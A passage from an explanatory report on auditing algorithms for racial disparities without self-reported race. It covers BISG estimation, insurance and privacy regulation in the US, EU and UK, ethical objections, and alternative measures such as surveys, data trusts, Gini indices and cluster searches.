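3. Check whether any gap is both statistically significant and larger than a set limit.
4. If so, test the outside data to find which inputs contribute to the gap.

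In June 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, proposed a more flexible version of the regulator's draft test. Insurers could choose other controls and other ways of estimating race. They would also control for the model's output, which could make the test far weaker. Suppose a model puts 30% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants in a high-risk class. The insurer charges $60 a month for that class and $40 for everyone else, so white applicants pay $46 on average and Black applicants pay $50. The regulator's draft could detect the $4 gap. A test that controls for risk class would find no gap, because everyone in the same class pays the same price, and could detect only disparities that arise after the model assigns the classes.

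The method in Colorado's draft also has problems. It uses estimated race in a regression, as Xin and colleagues did in a study of car insurance, where the estimates overstated the gap between Black and white drivers by about 30%. An error of that size would make a true gap of 4% appear to exceed a 5% limit. Understating the gap could hide a real problem. Xin and colleagues recommend using such tests as a diagnostic tool, and the draft partly does this by responding to a large gap with more testing.

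In Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024, New York State's financial regulator encourages insurers to measure whether their pricing and underwriting disproportionately harm protected groups. It doesn't expect them to collect more data on race for this purpose, and accepts race "reasonably inferred using accepted statistical methodologies". But New York City forbids inferred race in the audits it requires of hiring software. An insurer in the city can therefore estimate its customers' race to test its prices, but can't estimate job applicants' race for its hiring audit.

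### How privacy laws leave people out

State privacy laws can stop a company from measuring disparities. Many of these laws treat racial or ethnic origin as sensitive data and require a person's consent before a company uses it. Colorado's privacy rules extend this protection to inferences, such as a guess at someone's race from their surname and address. They allow some inferences without consent if the company deletes them within 24 hours, shares them with nobody and uses them for a purpose that would be obvious to a reasonable consumer. A job site could delete its estimates in time, but the exception might still not apply because few people would expect the site to estimate their race.

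Some state laws also exempt internal research, and a company could argue that a fairness test qualifies. Excluding a state's residents from the test is legally simpler. Osoba and colleagues explain that LinkedIn excludes residents of certain states from its racial measurements because of local privacy laws.

These exclusions can make a national result misleading. Suppose 20% of a platform's users live in excluded states, and each state has the same racial mix. If the racial gap in ranking quality is 1 point in the states the company tests and 6 points in the others, the national gap is 2 points, twice what the audit finds. Users in the excluded states, who have the strongest privacy rights, then have the least assurance that the platform treats them equally. An explicit exemption for fairness tests, with limits on data access and storage, could reduce this conflict between privacy and fairness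 testing.

### Why ethnicity data are restricted in the EU

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans the processing of personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin" unless an exception applies. The EU gives such data extra protection because misuse could seriously threaten people's fundamental rights, for example by making discrimination easier. One exception is explicit consent, but people must be free to refuse, which may be hard to establish if they are applying for a job or a loan. The exceptions for research and statistics depend on other EU or national laws.

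Inferred data can count as sensitive because Article 9 of the GDPR covers data that reveal a sensitive trait, even indirectly. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials to disclose their partners' names online. The court held that the names were sensitive data because readers could use them to deduce someone's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it added that Article 9's ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct.

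These rulings make it hard to argue that estimated ethnicity falls outside Article 9 because it is only a guess. A list of surnames isn't necessarily sensitive data just because some names are more common in one ethnic group. But a company that runs the list through software to estimate each person's ethnicity is deliberately producing sensitive data.

EU equality law bans indirect discrimination, a concept similar to disparate impact, and lets countries accept statistics as evidence of it. Companies can therefore be liable for ethnic disparities that privacy law makes hard to measure.

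### The AI Act's exception for detecting bias

The EU's AI Act addresses this conflict with a limited exception. As adopted in 2024, it let providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring, use sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The original text set six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
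2. The provider limits reuse of the data and applies strong security and privacy protections.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
4. No other party receives or gets access to the data.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

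An internal system like LinkedIn's is more compatible with the ban on access by other parties than Airbnb's, which sends names and photos to an outside partner. The ban could also prevent an independent auditor from checking individual ethnicity labels.

The exception originally left out most social media feeds and ordinary recommendation systems because they are not high-risk under the act. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending it to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to a Council of the European Union document. (A deployer uses a system that another company may have built.) The EU's data protection authorities responded in January 2026 that any use of the exception should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review.

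The EU adopted the change in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) identifies the law as Regulation 2026/1744, dated 8 July and published on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* confirms that the law extends the legal basis for using sensitive data but still requires that the use be strictly necessary. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the exception now has its own provision, Article 4a.

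The same package postponed many obligations for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These obligations include examining training and test data for possible bias. Companies therefore have wider permission to look for bias now, but many don't have to do so yet. The exception doesn't supply ethnicity data, so a platform still has to ask its users for it or find a reliable way to estimate it.

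### The United Kingdom

The UK has kept most of the GDPR but has a clearer exception for equality monitoring. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use data on racial or ethnic origin to check whether groups are treated equally, in order to promote or maintain equality. They can't use the data to make decisions about a particular person or in a way likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and people can tell them in writing to stop using their data. For example, a bank could use the exception to compare loan approval rates between ethnic groups, but not to decide whether to approve someone's loan.

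Private companies have no general duty to run such comparisons, although the Equality Act 2010 bans unjustified indirect discrimination. Public bodies must consider how their actions affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex.

Xin and colleagues note that a 2023 government report identified missing demographic data as a major barrier to detecting bias and considered proxies as a possible solution. The exception for equality monitoring doesn't distinguish between self-reported and estimated ethnicity, so it probably covers both. An organisation must still show that its estimates are accurate enough for the purpose.

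### What an auditor may do in each place

| Place | Ask people their race? | Estimate their race? | Is a test compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Usually, but most lenders outside the mortgage market can't | Generally yes | No general duty |
| US states with strict privacy laws | Yes, usually with consent | Often only with consent | Depends on the industry |
| New York City hiring tools | Yes, if answering is voluntary | Not for the required audit | Yes, every year |
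| New York State insurance | Regulator doesn't expect it | Yes, by accepted methods | Regulator encourages it |
| Colorado life insurance (2023 draft) | Draft relies on estimates instead | Yes, with BIFSG | Would be annual |
| EU | With explicit consent or under another exception | Only under an exception, such as Article 4a | Bias checks for high-risk systems, after a delay |
| UK | Yes, for equality monitoring | Probably, on the same terms | No general duty for private companies |

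A platform will struggle to run the same audit everywhere. The US has the best public data for estimating race, but the federal government now gives companies little reason to use it. The UK offers clearer legal permission but has no direct equivalent of the US surname tables. In the EU, a platform would need to document why it needs ethnicity data before it starts, and an outside auditor may not be able to see those data.

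## Is estimating race acceptable, and what are the alternatives?

Estimating people's race is easiest to defend when a company uses the estimates only to calculate totals, deletes them afterwards and is prepared to fix what it finds. Even then there are serious objections. Andrus and Villeneuve describe most of them in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), but don't conclude that companies should never use demographic data. The alternatives have problems too, because each misses some disparities.

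### People did not agree to it

Companies rarely ask customers before using BISG to estimate their race. Bogen found no sign that Meta lets users opt out of its estimates, and says the same of most organisations that use the method. Companies reply that they publish only totals and delete the individual estimates. Deletion protects people from leaks, but Andrus and Villeneuve point out that privacy can also mean having control over what data exist about oneself. Someone who objects to a company estimating their race may object just as much if the estimate is soon deleted.

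A better reply is that checks for discrimination have never depended entirely on consent. US employers must report the race of their workforce, and can record it by observation if an employee declines to answer. California's police must record the perceived race of people they stop. Checks that covered only volunteers could easily miss discrimination. However, the law requires employers and police to collect this data, while a company that decides by itself to estimate race has no such mandate.

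Letting people opt out is a reasonable compromise, because a few refusals add little uncertainty to the result. Suppose a lender approved half of the Black applicants in its audit. If 2% of all its Black applicants had opted out, the true approval rate would be between 49% and 51%. If the lender had instead included only people who opted in, and 6% had done so, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 97%. But an opt-out helps only people who know about it, so the company has to tell users about it clearly, not just in its privacy policy.

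### The categories don't fit, and the errors are uneven

BISG puts people into a few broad census categories. Andrus and Villeneuve note that health and education researchers have tried to separate Asian American and Pacific Islander groups, because a combined figure can hide the most disadvantaged ones. BISG can't separate these groups, and it can't represent people whose identity doesn't match any option on the census form.

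Estimates of race are also wrong much more often for some groups than for others. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) compared the self-reported race of 19,924 authors of social science articles with estimates from four tools. The best tool was wrong for 14% of authors overall and fewer than 10% of white authors, but for between 55% and 80% of authors in each of several other groups, including Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African authors. The study counted partly correct estimates as correct, so stricter scoring would give higher error rates. The tool used names without addresses, so BISG would probably do better for Black Americans in segregated areas.

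Women who take a husband's surname are another example. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, found that BIFSG correctly identified 65% of Asian men but only 55% of Asian women among voters in six southern US states. In North Carolina, it correctly identified just 11% of Hispanic women who had changed their surname and shared it with a partner of another race. Using their earlier surnames raised this to 51%. These women also differ politically from other women of their race, so the errors don't average out. Even BIRDiE, which uses surnames to correct weighted estimates, nearly doubled the apparent gender gap in party support among Asian voters.

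The best reply to the complaint about dignity is that a wrong guess counted only in a total does not insult anyone the way a wrong label on a letter or profile would. Lockhart and colleagues themselves recommend using name-based estimates for totals and not for individuals. This largely answers the complaint, but the audit is still less reliable for the people the method misidentifies.

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) show in *Who Gets Counted?* that skipping people with ambiguous names can distort an audit's results. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, to identify the race of about 20,000 North Carolina voters from their names. It labelled only half of the voters, and 89% of those labels were correct. Older Black voters were especially likely to go unlabelled. The true age gap between white and Black voters was 4.3 years, but researchers using the model's labels would have overstated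 it by six years.

### The company could reuse the estimates

A platform's racial estimates could end up in its advertising system or with a government agency, because organisations often find new uses for data and tools they already have. For example, in 2019 the US government developed PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, to help choose rehabilitation programmes. In March 2020 officials told the Bureau of Prisons to use it in deciding who could move to home confinement during the pandemic. According to *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines* (McCullough and Villeneuve, 2025), the new use led to racially disparate outcomes.

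Deleting the estimates reduces this risk. Refusing to run an audit would not remove it, because the census tables are public and any company with customers' names and addresses can run BISG. In this respect, estimating race may be safer than asking, because self-reports are more accurate and a company can't recreate them after deleting them, so it has more reason to keep them. McCullough and Villeneuve, who strongly favour self-reports, acknowledge that estimates can pose fewer privacy risks.

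An audit leaves a company with software for estimating race and staff who know how to use it, so access to the software needs limits. Meta said its analysts would need approval from a committee of civil rights, legal and other staff before using its BISG tools. This requirement and LinkedIn's encryption both guard against careless employees, but neither protects users if the company changes its policy.

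### A finding can harm a whole group

Suppose a lender publishes figures showing that Black borrowers default more often than white borrowers. This satisfies every privacy rule, because nobody can learn anything about a particular borrower. But the figures don't show why the groups differ, so readers may overlook the effects of lower pay or past discrimination and conclude that Black people are naturally worse at repaying loans. Other lenders may then treat them worse as a result. Andrus and Villeneuve describe this as studying race instead of racism.

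A company can reduce this harm by reporting what its system did and investigating the cause. "The model refuses many Black applicants who would have repaid" identifies the lender's mistake, whereas "Black applicants have lower scores" could lead readers to blame the applicants. The company still can't control how others use its results. Someone could use Coots and colleagues' finding that Black borrowers paid less than their risk warranted to argue for charging them more. But if companies published only findings that nobody could misuse, the public would rarely learn about real disparities.

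### The cost of not measuring

Missing data also harm the groups that these objections aim to protect. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, US health authorities asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but it was often missing from most state and local records. Andrus and Villeneuve explain that this largely hid the particular danger to Black, Indigenous and Latino communities until the data and the methods for estimating race improved. Researchers also had to estimate taxpayers' race to show that the US tax authority audited Black taxpayers at several times the rate of others.

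The Partnership on AI notes that marginalised communities have themselves argued for collecting demographic data, because they need it to prove discrimination. But measuring a disparity does not correct it, and if a company does not intend to act on the result, its users bear the risks of estimation and get little in return. Andrus and Villeneuve argue that some systems do more harm by existing than by being biased, and that a fairness test can distract from this by making such a system seem easy to fix.

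### Where the two main guides differ

McCullough and Villeneuve's guidelines for the Partnership on AI and Bogen's guide for the Center for Democracy & Technology both recommend that companies involve the affected communities and limit how they use and store data. They differ mainly on consent.

McCullough and Villeneuve base their position on people's right to choose whether, how and for what purpose a dataset represents them. They want people to opt in and to be able to reconsider later. They place estimation at the bottom of a scale from no self-identification to full self-identification. Bogen also prefers self-reports, but treats estimation as a legitimate option because US civil rights enforcement has relied on it for decades. Bogen, who previously worked at Meta on some of the projects in the guide, questions whether an opt-in system can detect widespread discrimination.

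Bogen's view is more convincing for race in the US, where researchers have tested the methods extensively and the disparities can be large. The case for requiring consent is much stronger for traits such as sexual orientation, which nobody can reliably observe and where even a wrong guess can put someone in danger. Bogen also warns against guessing such traits.

Lockhart and colleagues go further than either guide and say that researchers sometimes shouldn't use name-based estimates at all. A UK government advisory body cited by Bogen suggested that estimation might be acceptable, with strong safeguards, if it detects bias better than true demographic data would, works only at group level, or has no realistic alternative.

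### Asking people directly

Self-reports can reveal disparities that BISG would miss, such as those affecting Native Americans, multiracial people or a particular Asian nationality. But it is difficult to get enough answers from a representative group. At LinkedIn, only about 6% of US members have answered.

A low response rate can even make a disparity appear reversed. Suppose a platform has 10,000 Black users and 10,000 white users, and its algorithm serves 20% of the Black users and 10% of the white users badly. The survey is answered by 6% of white users, however well the algorithm serves them, and by 6% of the Black users it serves well. Black users it serves badly trust the platform less, and only 2% of them answer. The survey would then show the algorithm serving about 8% of Black respondents and 10% of white respondents badly.

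| | Badly served users who answer | All users who answer | Badly served, according to the survey | Badly served, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black users | 40 | 520 | 8% | 20% |
| White users | 60 | 600 | 10% | 10% |

In the survey, Black users would appear to get slightly better service. Inviting a random sample wouldn't fix this, because the same people could still refuse.

Paying people should produce more answers, but it could also lead poorer people to give up more of their privacy. Bogen describes a data company that offered Māori speakers $45 an hour to record their language. Advocates for Māori control of data objected, and wanted Māori people to build their own tools or at least be close partners in the work. Involving an organisation that people trust may work better than money alone. In research by Microsoft, disabled people were most comfortable sharing their data when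 disability organisations were directly involved in collecting it.

### Giving the data to a third party

In 2017 the researchers Michael Veale and Reuben Binns proposed that a trusted third party could hold people's sensitive data and test companies' algorithms for discrimination, so the companies would never need to see anyone's race. Instagram's survey, which split users' answers between outside institutions, used a similar idea.

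A third party could also get more use out of each person's answer about race. Suppose it recruits 50,000 people who state their race once and agree to let it use that answer to test many companies. If 10% of them are customers of a particular lender, the third party can test that lender on 5,000 people without asking anyone about race again. The third party could also choose the metric.

This arrangement can detect only what shows up in the volunteers' data, so it has the same selection problem as a company's own survey. A large central store of racial data would also attract hackers, and a government might demand access to it. Encryption reduces the risk from hackers more than the risk from governments. Companies also have little reason to cooperate unless a law requires it.

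### Letting communities decide

A company can also give the affected groups power over the categories, the tests and the uses of their data. Andrus and Villeneuve discuss two ways to do this. In a data cooperative, members pool their data and govern it together. In a data trust, an independent trustee manages the data on their behalf. Either could refuse a company's request or insist on a different test.

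This approach could reveal problems a company would not think to look for. For example, Indigenous tribes that ran their own data projects rejected outside definitions of membership based on "blood quantum", a person's fraction of Indigenous ancestry. An audit using the tribe's own definition would count different people and could reach a different result. Members may also care about something other than approval rates, such as how a lender treats people who fall behind on payments.

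Community control doesn't supply missing data, however, and a cooperative may need technical help to run a test. Members of a group can also disagree about an audit, and if their representatives refuse it, a member who suspects discrimination loses a way to prove it. Data from people who join can also reveal things about those who don't. If a cooperative's data showed that certain browsing habits were common among its members, a company could use those habits to identify other people in the same group.

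### Measures that need no groups

Some measures ignore race altogether. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) distinguishes measures that compare groups from those that describe how evenly a platform spreads attention among everyone. The best-known measure of evenness is the Gini index, which economists use for income. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) gives a version for recommendations. Applied to users, with n users ranked from the fewest views (j = 1) to the most (j = n), it is:

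Gini index = (sum of (2j − n − 1) × views of user j) / (n × total views)

The index is 0 if everyone gets the same number of views, and close to 1 if one person out of many gets them all. Researchers at Twitter published a study in 2022 that used such inequality measures to examine its timeline. A platform can calculate these measures for every user without collecting or estimating anything sensitive.

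But they can't detect a racial gap. In the example below, a platform changes its algorithm, and four users get different numbers of views.

| User | Views before | Views after |
|---|---|---|
| Black user 1 | 40 | 20 |
| Black user 2 | 10 | 10 |
| White user 1 | 30 | 40 |
| White user 2 | 20 | 30 |
| Black average | 25 | 15 |
| White average | 25 | 35 |
| Gini index | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The index is the same because the four numbers are the same (10, 20, 30 and 40), but the racial gap has grown from nothing to 20 views. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (2024), a case study of Twitter, makes the more hopeful argument in its title. Spreading attention more evenly should narrow a racial gap if one group already gets much less attention. If everyone gets the same number of views, there can be no gap. But attention on social media is usually so unequal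 that the index is compatible with a very large gap.

Another approach, individual fairness, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. For example, two loan applicants with nearly identical finances should get nearly identical interest rates. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that somebody has to define "similar", and that the rule can still produce disparities between groups. If a lender counts living in different ZIP codes as a relevant difference, it can charge more in Black neighbourhoods and still satisfy the rule.

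### Searching for badly served clusters

Software can also look, without knowing anyone's race, for clusters of people whom an algorithm serves badly. Bogen describes how Amazon researchers grouped speakers by how well they expected the company's voice assistant, Alexa, to understand them. Researchers at Meta proposed using friendships instead. People tend to be friends with others like themselves, so the method checks whether people who are close in the social network get similar results. It's unclear whether either company has used its method in practice.

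A cluster search can find problems that nobody thought to test for, such as poor results for people who share an accent and an old phone. The company can then help those people whatever their race. But the search can't show that a racial group is worse off, and it can miss a large racial gap. Suppose the software sorts 1,000 users into ten clusters of 100, each with 10 Black users and 90 white users. In each cluster, the algorithm makes errors for 30% of Black users and 10% of white users. Every cluster then has 12 errors, so the search finds no difference between them, even though Black users have three times the error rate of white users.

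The search can also raise false alarms, because if the company examines enough clusters, some will have bad results by chance. The company should use new data to check any cluster it finds. Wang and colleagues note a related problem with methods that try to improve results for the worst-off group. The software may group people who have little in common except that the model happened to be wrong about them.

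### When names and areas don't work

Outside the US, commercial tools that guess origin from names are an unreliable substitute for BISG. *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin* tested one of these tools on researchers' names. The tool identified most Polish, Pakistani and Vietnamese names correctly but did poorly with Nepalese and Tanzanian ones. It failed completely for some countries, mainly in Latin America, perhaps because people there often have Spanish or Portuguese names.

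Even a correct guess at a name's origin may not reveal the person's ethnicity. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* warns that inference from names does not show which ethnicity people would state for themselves. Many Black Britons with Caribbean ancestry have English surnames, for example, so an audit based on names would count them as white.

In some countries the important divisions are not racial. Germany's official statistics have long recorded "migration background", which depends on whether a person or at least one parent was born without German citizenship. A Turkish surname doesn't show this, because the person and both parents may have been born German citizens. In India some surnames suggest a caste, but others are common to many castes, and some people drop their surname to avoid being identified. Estimating their caste would undermine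 that choice, and a leak could expose people to serious discrimination.

Religion can be easier to estimate, as ℓBISG's results for Lebanon showed. However, Dasanaike points out that Lebanese women keep their family name when they marry but register to vote in their husband's home district, so a method that relies partly on the district can misclassify a woman who marries outside her sect.

Northern Ireland shows that a law can make direct questions work better. Employers with more than ten full-time staff must monitor whether their workers come from the Protestant or Catholic community. If a worker doesn't answer, the employer can use other evidence, such as which school the worker attended. This is also estimation, but a public law authorises it and workers can know about it.

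In a country like France, which rejects racial categories on principle, researchers can still test how a system responds to names. They can submit identical job applications under names common in different communities, much as Edelman and colleagues did with guest accounts on Airbnb. This test requires no data on real people's ethnicity. It can detect a hiring tool that reacts to names, but not one that ignores names and disadvantages people because of where they live.

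A platform that wants to estimate ethnicity in a new country will first have to ask at least some people what their ethnicity is. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) argues that nobody can know the error rate of a name-based method in a new setting without comparing its estimates with self-reports. If the platform can't get enough reliable answers to check its estimates, it shouldn't use them to claim that it treats people equally.
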